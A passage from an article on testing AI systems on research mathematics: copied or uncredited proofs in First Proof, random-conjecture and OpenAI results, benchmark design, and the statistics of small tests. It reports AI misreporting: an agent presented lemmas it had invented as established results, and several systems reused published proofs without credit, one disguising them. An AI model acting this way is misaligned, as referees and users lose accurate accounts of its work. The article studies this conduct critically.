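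The agent proved that the lower density is zero by looking at places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. For example, 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85. Their sum is 206, so no number from 207 to 242 is a sum of the required kind. Similar gaps appear wherever the powers nearly coincide, and the agent used them in an inductive argument to show that the share of numbers that are such sums comes arbitrarily close to zero.

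In a sample of problems the agent failed to solve, it often relied on unproved lemmas that it described as established results. Tsoukalas and colleagues looked these up and found the agent had invented them. A reader might accept such a lemma in an ordinary written proof, but Lean does not accept a proof with an unproved step.

However, Lean would accept a copied proof as well as an original one, so its check does not show where an argument came from. Problem 152, one of the nine that the agent proved, is also the one that models in the OpenFrontiers test solved only after finding a public Lean proof.

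### Uncredited sources in First Proof

First Proof's June batch should have been better protected against copying, because its human solutions had never been public. Even so, model solutions to two of its problems closely resembled published work.

Problem 1 is about automorphisms, rearrangements of a mathematical structure that preserve all its relations and operations. It asks for a structure in which each automorphism has a simple description in terms of some finite set of elements, but no single finite set works for every automorphism. Dariusz Kalociński and Theodore Slaman, who contributed the problem, built an example from the rational numbers under addition.

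The solutions from GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness resembled both each other and Dan Turetsky's published work. Referees called the missing citations "egregious". ProofCouncil's solution used ideas very similar to those in the contributors' own proof, but it could hardly have copied that proof, which was unpublished. Resemblance alone therefore does not show that a system took its argument from an existing source. The case that GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness did so is stronger because Turetsky's work was public.

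Problem 2 was Richard Schwartz's variant of his own theorem about paper Möbius bands, which settled a conjecture that had been open for almost 50 years. Schwartz wrote before the test that a good graduate student who knew the published proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who did not might need years. A correct answer is therefore much more impressive if the system did not know the proof.

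The three successful systems almost certainly drew on Schwartz's paper. Parts of ProofCouncil's solution follow it line by line without citing it. The UCLA harness presented the same arguments, lightly disguised, and cited two much older authors on Möbius bands but not Schwartz. One referee, whose identity Abouzaid and colleagues say readers can deduce, found this "pretty shocking". GPT-5.5 Pro cited the paper, but only as background for the second half of its proof, although the first half also followed it closely. Momus, the system that failed, treated Schwartz's theorem as if it settled the question, but the theorem applies only to bands that bend without stretching, and the maps in Problem 2 stretch and shrink the edges of the triangles.

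These solutions involved more than copying, and different parts of one proof can have different origins. Translating the proof into a different class of maps takes real mathematical work, and the second half of ProofCouncil's solution includes a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees.

The referees recorded missing credit to sources in 10 of the 17 solutions that passed in June, but in only 5 of the 22 that failed. Wrong citations, by contrast, were more common in failed proofs. Referees may have looked less carefully for missing sources once they had decided to reject a proof. It could also be that systems succeed most often when they can follow something already in print.

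In October, First Proof judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions, compared with four for GPT-6 Astra, the model ProofCouncil is built on, so better citations seem to come partly from extra checking. These scores measure whether a solution credits earlier work, not how much of the solution is original.

### Two hundred random conjectures

Erdős problems and First Proof questions are both selected collections. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* took a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers, most of them posted online after early February 2026, with at most one conjecture per paper. GPT-5.6 Sol tried each conjecture first, with the full paper and web search. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the unresolved conjectures, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that still remained. The two later models had notes from the earlier attempts but no web search.

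The models produced 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, which together are candidate solutions to 62.5% of the conjectures. A fresh copy of each model then reviewed that model's solutions, and 84% passed. No expert checked the mathematics, and a model may well miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, so the true success rate could be considerably lower.

The counterexamples that passed were mostly simple. The reviewing models classed about 60% of those from the first two attempts as "off-the-shelf", meaning that they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. The rest were standard constructions. In the third attempt, five of six were less obvious.

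Many of the counterexamples from the first two attempts may have refuted only the wording of a conjecture. One counterexample to a number theory conjecture was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single vertex. The mathematicians who posed those conjectures had probably meant to exclude such cases. The same problem affected 50 of Aletheia's answers. Some conjectures may also have been easy because nobody had seriously tried to settle them. Mathematicians sometimes state a conjecture because they expect somebody to prove it soon.

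Several of the proofs also had close sources. Some followed almost immediately from known theorems. Nine concerned conjectures that had been settled in a later paper or in a revision of the original one, though in three of those nine the model still gave its own argument. An existing proof therefore does not always mean that the model copied it. Other proofs appeared original, but the people who sorted them were not specialists in the relevant fields.

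Asking the models for precise citations made the sources easier to trace. First attempts cited a median of two works besides the paper that stated the conjecture. But some of these responses seemed to focus more on reviewing the literature than on solving the problem, so the team switched off web search for the later attempts.

Seven of the 11 proofs from the third attempt also built on results in the notes from the first two attempts without crediting them. The team knew the model had been given these results because the notes were in the prompt. This is good evidence that a missing citation does not mean a model worked independently.

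### OpenAI's 372 results

Some of the most impressive connections came from an unreleased OpenAI model that produced the 372 results the company published on October 6, 2026. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that the results resolved or made substantial progress on open problems, and that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt.

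Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved, and that the model solved special cases of another 27%. The release includes a complete Lean proof for 42% of the problems. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, compared with more than half of the candidate solutions to the random conjectures, so the model was not mainly exploiting badly worded statements.

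The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Earlier proofs had excluded zeros only from a thin region that keeps narrowing, not from a whole strip. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and Leech and colleagues quote a verdict that it contains "nothing much" original. They also quote the mathematician Frank Calegari as saying that nobody imagined a result this strong would come without a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Combining known methods can evidently produce results that experts thought were out of reach.

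Roman Sauer recognised his own technique in two of the other solutions. The technique replaces a manifold, a space that looks flat at close range, with a measurable foliated object. This object comes from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. Sauer had used the technique in a paper with Sabine Braun on a notion of curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in a later paper. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer writes that the technique and both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, which "could not be farther apart", and calls the solutions "deeply creative".

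OpenAI's model applied Sauer's technique, which few people use, to two unrelated problems. By contrast, no system recognised the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture in Problem 3 of First Proof's June batch. The conjecture is probably better known than Sauer's technique, so obscurity alone does not determine which connections a model makes.

The two cases do not show how reliably OpenAI's model makes such connections, because the release covers only its successes among about 4,000 attempted problems. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten results, along with summaries of the model's attempts. For the other 362, readers can compare the proofs with the literature but cannot see how the model arrived at them.

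### Is recombination research?

Some mathematicians see nothing unusual in results that combine known methods. Sauer mentions a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and apply them "again and again". By that standard, good researchers reuse techniques in new settings. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that it was a mistake to call these systems "just a search engine". A model had once pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on.

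Others want to keep such results separate from new discoveries. Feng and colleagues argue that only expert mathematicians can judge how significant a solution is, even if a computer can check that it is correct. In their experience, published human results rarely turn out to repeat earlier work, while AI solutions to Erdős problems often do. They attribute this to many of the AI solutions being so simple that nobody would have paid attention to them if a person had found them. Daniel Litt complained in February that parts of the internet had "vastly overhyped" every individual result, though this was eight months before OpenAI's release.

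Henry Wilton, a group theorist, objects to how OpenAI presents its results, for reasons that don't depend on whether the proofs are original. In Proofs and Prompts, he says a serious scientific discussion of these systems requires knowing how the company chose the problems and how often the model failed. He also objects that OpenAI does not name authors for the papers, and that its models learned to reason from work that mathematicians had made freely available.

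Whether a model found or derived a correct proof matters a great deal for predicting how it will do on other problems, though it may not matter much to a mathematician who only needs the theorem. Finding a remark from 1981 is useful, but it is little evidence of how a model will perform when nobody has written down the answer. Adapting a method from one field to another is a more general ability, and a model that has done it twice can probably do it again.

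Even a thorough literature search may not settle whether a result is new. Feng and colleagues think people may have discovered all the apparently new AI solutions to Erdős problems years ago, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and never published them because they did not seem important enough.

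## How to design and read tests on unpublished problems

Experts often cannot tell whether a model found a proof in the literature or derived it. If test designers use unpublished problems, a model cannot copy the author's solution, because nobody else has seen it. The answer may still follow from somebody else's paper. Secrecy also limits which models the organisers can use for screening, who can check the grading and how often the organisers can reuse the problems.

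### Screening without leaking the problem

Asking a strong model is the easiest way to find out whether a problem restates a known result, but it sends the problem to a company whose models may later take the test. Before First Proof's February batch, the organisers turned off the setting that lets companies train on users' chats. Abouzaid and colleagues noted that Google still kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. By their reading of the terms of service, Google could keep chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years. The team posted its answers in encrypted form before the test, which fixed them without revealing them.

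Torres (2026) reports in *No. 025* that the Dresden mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun believe an OpenAI proof drew on their private ChatGPT conversations about the same problem. The report is second-hand and the allegation is unproven, but organisers who paste a test problem into an ordinary chatbot can't rule out a similar leak.

In June, First Proof avoided the risk of leaking its problems by screening them through a service that stored no data, but this excluded GPT-5.5 Pro, so the screening was weaker than the test. Organisers could run an open-weight model on their own computers without leaking anything, but a weaker model will probably recognise fewer restatements. A person can also search the literature in general terms without revealing the problem, but this works only if they can guess the other field's vocabulary, which is the hard part of a reformulation problem.

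### Publishing the problems or keeping them private

First Proof releases its problems, human solutions, AI solutions, referee reports and logs after each batch, so anyone can check the grading and other researchers can build on the material. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the June solutions and referee reports to test software that grades proofs. Because its AI agents could search the web, the team blocked GitHub and First Proof's website and audited the pages the agents visited.

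Because each batch of problems is published, it works as a clean test only once. Replacing it is slow. The First Proof team estimates that a typical mathematician may create and solve only a few suitable questions a year.

FrontierMath keeps nearly all its problems private, so Epoch AI can run the same set on new models for years. But outsiders cannot check the answer key, and Epoch eventually found errors affecting 42% of the problems. Readers also have to trust that companies do not train on problems they have seen. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to (18%) and 10 of the 20 held back (50%).

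These scores give no sign that access helped. But if the two sets were equally hard, a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The held-back problems were therefore probably easier, which could hide some benefit from access.

Even a secret problem set becomes less useful as models improve. The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 in June 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, according to henry's (2026) article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

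### Short answers, written proofs and Lean

A computer can grade a number or formula in seconds, but few theorems have that form. When Zhang and colleagues extracted 14,747 theorems from papers posted in mid-2022, only 407 had a single exact answer. After they removed trivial ones, 280 questions remained, under 2% of the theorems. This filtering excluded most inequalities and existence results. A model can also guess a short answer or reach it by a faulty argument.

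Written proofs cover far more of mathematics, but experts have to read them. First Proof needed about 30 referees for 39 solutions in June, and needs fresh readers for every new system. Software can replace some referees but is less accurate. In *LemmaBench*, human experts also accepted between 67% and 83% of the proofs that a language model had accepted, depending on which model wrote and judged them.

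Writing a proof in Lean removes nearly all doubt about whether it is correct but can make it much longer. OpenAI's 18-page solution to the unit distance problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of that code derives a deep theorem that the Lean library lacked. The library probably also lacks most results from obscure literature, so a Lean-based test may make small subfields look harder for reasons unrelated to a model's training data.

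### Search, repeated attempts and blank answers

Web access does not spoil a test whose solutions are offline, as Epoch AI points out in *FrontierMath Tier 4*. It also brings the test closer to how mathematicians work. For reformulation problems, organisers should run both open-book and closed-book versions, because the difference between the scores helps show whether the model lacked the source.

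Organisers also have to set the number of attempts in advance and report the result of each. A single attempt estimates what a user gets from one query. Twenty attempts show whether the model can solve the problem at all, but someone still has to recognise the correct answer among them.

A penalty for wrong answers discourages bluffing. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs c points, a system that is right with probability p can expect p − c(1 − p) points from answering. Answering pays only when

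p > c/(1 + c)

Raising the penalty from 1, as in First Proof's October batch, to 3 would move the threshold from 50% to 75%.

The total score then reflects both ability and caution. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, a system with seven right answers and three wrong ones scores 4, and so does a system with four right answers and six blanks. Organisers should publish the numbers of right, wrong and blank answers separately. Blanks also hide partial progress, since a model that recognises the right theorem but cannot finish the proof may leave the answer blank to avoid the penalty. Logs like those First Proof publishes record some of this progress.

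### Problems taken from new papers

Organisers can use results too recent for the models to have trained on, instead of asking mathematicians for unpublished problems. *LemmaBench* extracts lemmas from papers posted in a chosen week. A language model then adds the definitions and assumptions that each lemma needs, because a statement such as "if F is reciprocal, then G and H are even" can't be understood outside its paper.

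The first batch, from late August 2025, contained 376 lemmas, of which about 240 made sense on their own after this step. GPT-5 proved 12.3% of these, as judged by GPT-5 itself. Human experts confirmed 83% of the accepted proofs they read, so if the judge rejected no correct proofs, GPT-5 actually proved about 10%. The best score in the 2026 batches was 40.8%.

This design takes little effort and gives large samples, and organisers can choose which fields to draw from. But the solutions are public from the start, so a model with web access could find them in the paper. Each batch also stops being a reliable test once newer models have trained on that week's papers.

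Since February 2026, LemmaBench has discarded any lemma that carries a reference, because such lemmas only restate known results. This is sensible for a test of proving new lemmas, but the discarded lemmas would be a good starting point for a test of recognising old results in new settings.

### Open problems and Tao's criticisms

Problems that nobody has solved are another way to keep solutions out of the training data. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao said that most evidence about AI and open problems did not come from controlled experiments. Adamczewski and Bloom summarise four shortcomings that Tao identified:

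- People announce successes and not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate.
- They often do not disclose the number of attempts or the cost.
- It is unclear how much human mathematicians guided the system.
- It is unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature.

Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. Their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, addresses these complaints with a fixed list of 68 conjectures, one unaided attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and a published result for every problem. Bloom chose conjectures whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark only partly answers the fourth complaint, because a problem with no known solution may still follow from known results.

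A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four systems, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 from Anthropic and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, solved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture, from 1931, during the same run, but Epoch did not count it because the solution cost $405 at the model's actual prices. OpenAI had not yet published those prices at the time of the run, so Epoch had used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high.

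Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Counting the original run, the model solved one of its two scored problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. It solved the 1931 problem in two of four attempts, and two other problems in one of three attempts each. It made 172 attempts at another 56 conjectures and solved none. The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computation, compared with about $20,000 for the scored run. Bad luck in a single attempt therefore explains a few of the failures, but probably not most.

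By October 29, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page. The count includes Epoch's extra attempts and OpenAI's October release, so it is not any one model's score. But it does show that the September scores were a poor guide to which problems AI could solve. Models that train on these solutions will have to be tested on a shorter list. Other lists are shrinking too. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how AI systems and people using them solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026.

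FrontierMath Erdős gives no credit for connecting a conjecture to another famous problem. A model that found such a connection but could not prove either statement would score zero, even though mathematicians might value the connection highly.

The four designs differ in what a failure can reveal about the use of known results:

| Test | Solutions | Grading | What a failure can show about reformulation problems |
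|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof | Unpublished until after the test | Expert referees | A possible missed connection, if the human proof relies on a published theorem |
| FrontierMath | Private, though OpenAI has seen some | Exact answer | Very little, unless someone inspects the model's work |
| LemmaBench | Public, but newer than the models' training data | Language model | A possible missed connection, if the paper's proof uses an older theorem |
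| FrontierMath Erdős | Unknown when the test began | Lean | Almost nothing, because a suitable published theorem may not exist |

### What ten problems can show

A score out of ten is a rough estimate of how often a system would solve similar problems. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works reasonably well for small samples, gives a range of long-run success rates that fit the score. If a system solves a fraction q of n problems, the 95% interval is

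[q + z²/(2n) ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For seven out of ten, the middle of the interval is 64% and it extends 25 points either way. First Proof's October scores give these ranges:

| System | Correct, out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 60–98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 40–89% |
| MerLean | 4 | 17–69% |
| Siege | 3 | 11–60% |
| Humanize | 0 | 0–28% |

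The formula assumes the problems are independent random draws from one large pool. First Proof's organisers chose problems for balance across fields and difficulty, so the uncertainty about research mathematics in general is larger than the formula gives.

When two systems take the same test, it is better to compare them on the problems that only one of them solved than to check whether their intervals overlap, because the intervals ignore which problems each system solved. In October, ProofCouncil solved three problems that GPT-6 Astra failed, and GPT-6 Astra solved one that ProofCouncil failed. If the two systems were equally good, each of these four problems would be like a coin toss, and four tosses split 3–1 or 4–0 about 63% of the time. The batch is therefore very weak evidence that ProofCouncil is better than the model it is built on.

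GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems that Humanize failed, and the reverse never happened. If the two systems were equally good, a split this one-sided would occur only 1.6% of the time, as often as seven coin tosses all land the same way, so the difference is probably real. On a ten-problem test, one system must solve at least six more problems than the other before the probability of such a gap arising by chance falls below 5%.

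Comparing batches is harder because the problems change. By First Proof's count, ProofCouncil's score rose from seven problems in June to nine in October. If the underlying success rate had stayed the same, the chance of a gap at least this large would be about 58% by Fisher's exact test. If the June score is instead taken as the six passes in the published verdicts, the chance is about 30%. Even a larger gap could reflect easier problems or different grading. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 70% success rate from a 90% one with separate sets of problems, organisers would need about 60 problems in each set.

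Adding problems to a test does not help much in comparing models if nearly every answer is wrong. On FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 problems, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1–10%. The other four models solved none, which gives an interval of 0–5%. The scored run alone cannot establish that GPT-6 Astra was better than the others at these problems.

### What screening removes

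First Proof's screening makes the test a cleaner measure of originality, because a model is less likely to succeed by looking up the answer. It also removes the successes most useful for measuring how well models recognise known results.

Suppose 40 candidate problems restate published theorems and a screening model recognises 30 of them. The organisers drop those 30 and keep the other ten. If the same model then fails all ten in the final test, it appears to recognise none of the restated theorems, although it recognised 75% of the original 40.

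Other tests also discount solutions that come from recognising a known result. The launch post for a separate set of open problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, warned that a solution relying on an existing result unknown to the problem's contributors would be much weaker evidence of progress. It exempted solutions that adapt known results in new ways. This rule is reasonable for measuring new mathematics, but organisers who want to find out why models miss existing mathematics should keep the discounted solutions and score them separately.

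The simplest improvement would be to publish the problems that screening removes, along with which models recognised the source and how long each took. First Proof dropped two such problems in June, which is too few to estimate a rate, but several batches together would begin to show which connections models find easily.

### A test of recognising known results

A test of this skill could use pairs of problems that each follow from a published theorem, one from a well-studied subfield and the other from a little-studied one. Experts who know each theorem would rate how hard it is to adapt and how long the remaining proof is, and the organisers would pair problems with similar ratings. The organisers would measure coverage by counting the texts that state or explain each theorem, since even a well-studied subfield can contain obscure results.

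Each problem would appear in two wordings, one in the vocabulary of the source theorem and one in the vocabulary of another field. A mathematician would check that the two are equivalent. This gives four groups of questions:

| | Well-studied subfield | Little-studied subfield |
|---|---|---|
| Source theorem's vocabulary | A | B |
| Another field's vocabulary | C | D |

If poor coverage is the main cause of failure, scores should be lower in B than in A, even though the wording makes the theorem obvious to anyone who knows it. If models mostly miss connections, scores should drop from A to C and from B to D. Low scores in all four groups would suggest execution failures or a problem with the test. Giving the model increasing amounts of help on the questions it fails would then separate those causes further.

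The best problems would come from mathematicians who have just noticed a connection but not yet posted it, as Milojević and Sudakov had with their problem on weighted random bits. The source theorem is then public, but its link to the problem is not. Organisers should not drop problems because a model solves them. They should also include some problems with no known source, and some near-copies in which one hypothesis fails, so that a model cannot succeed by always applying the most familiar theorem.

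Sixty pairs would be enough to detect a fairly large difference. Suppose a model solves both problems in 20 pairs, neither in 15, only the well-studied one in 18 and only the little-studied one in 7. It then scores 63% on the well-studied problems and 45% on the little-studied ones. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 7 would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so this 18-point gap would only just pass the usual 5% threshold.

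With two wordings, 60 pairs give 240 questions, and running each five times gives 1,200 answers. At October's average cost per problem, those answers would cost about $4,300 for GPT-6 Astra and $227,000 for ProofCouncil. Grading would be the main obstacle, so most questions would probably need short answers, with experts reading a random sample of the full solutions. The organisers should also give some questions to mathematicians from neighbouring fields, with the same search tools and a fixed time limit. If none of them finds a connection that a model missed, the model's failure is little evidence of a weakness specific to AI.

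### Reading one mathematician's private problem

Many reports of failure come from a mathematician who tries one unpublished problem on one model. Such a report can establish that the model failed under particular conditions, but it cannot establish a limit on what the model can do. If a model fails all of k independent runs, its true success rate per run could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

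at the 95% level. That is 95% after one failure, 45% after five and 14% after 20. These limits apply only to the same model with the same prompt, tools and time limit.

A mathematician who tests a model should first check that the official answer is right, ideally with a second expert who has not seen the model's answer. The mathematician can then use fresh sessions to find out whether the model can state the theorem that the solution relies on, and whether it solves the problem when given that theorem. A report of the test should give the exact model, date, settings, tools and number of attempts, and include the full output.

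Collections of anecdotes about AI failures have the same selection bias that Tao found in announcements of success. Mathematicians are more likely to write about a surprising failure than a routine correct answer, so even a hundred anecdotes don't give a failure rate. A group of mathematicians could fix this by registering their problems before testing models on them and reporting every result.

Failures also go out of date quickly. All four systems failed Guth's problem in June, and the Ansatz harness apparently solved it in September, though the human solution was already public by then. Someone who keeps a problem private can try it on each new model without that complication, as long as no company has trained on the earlier conversations.
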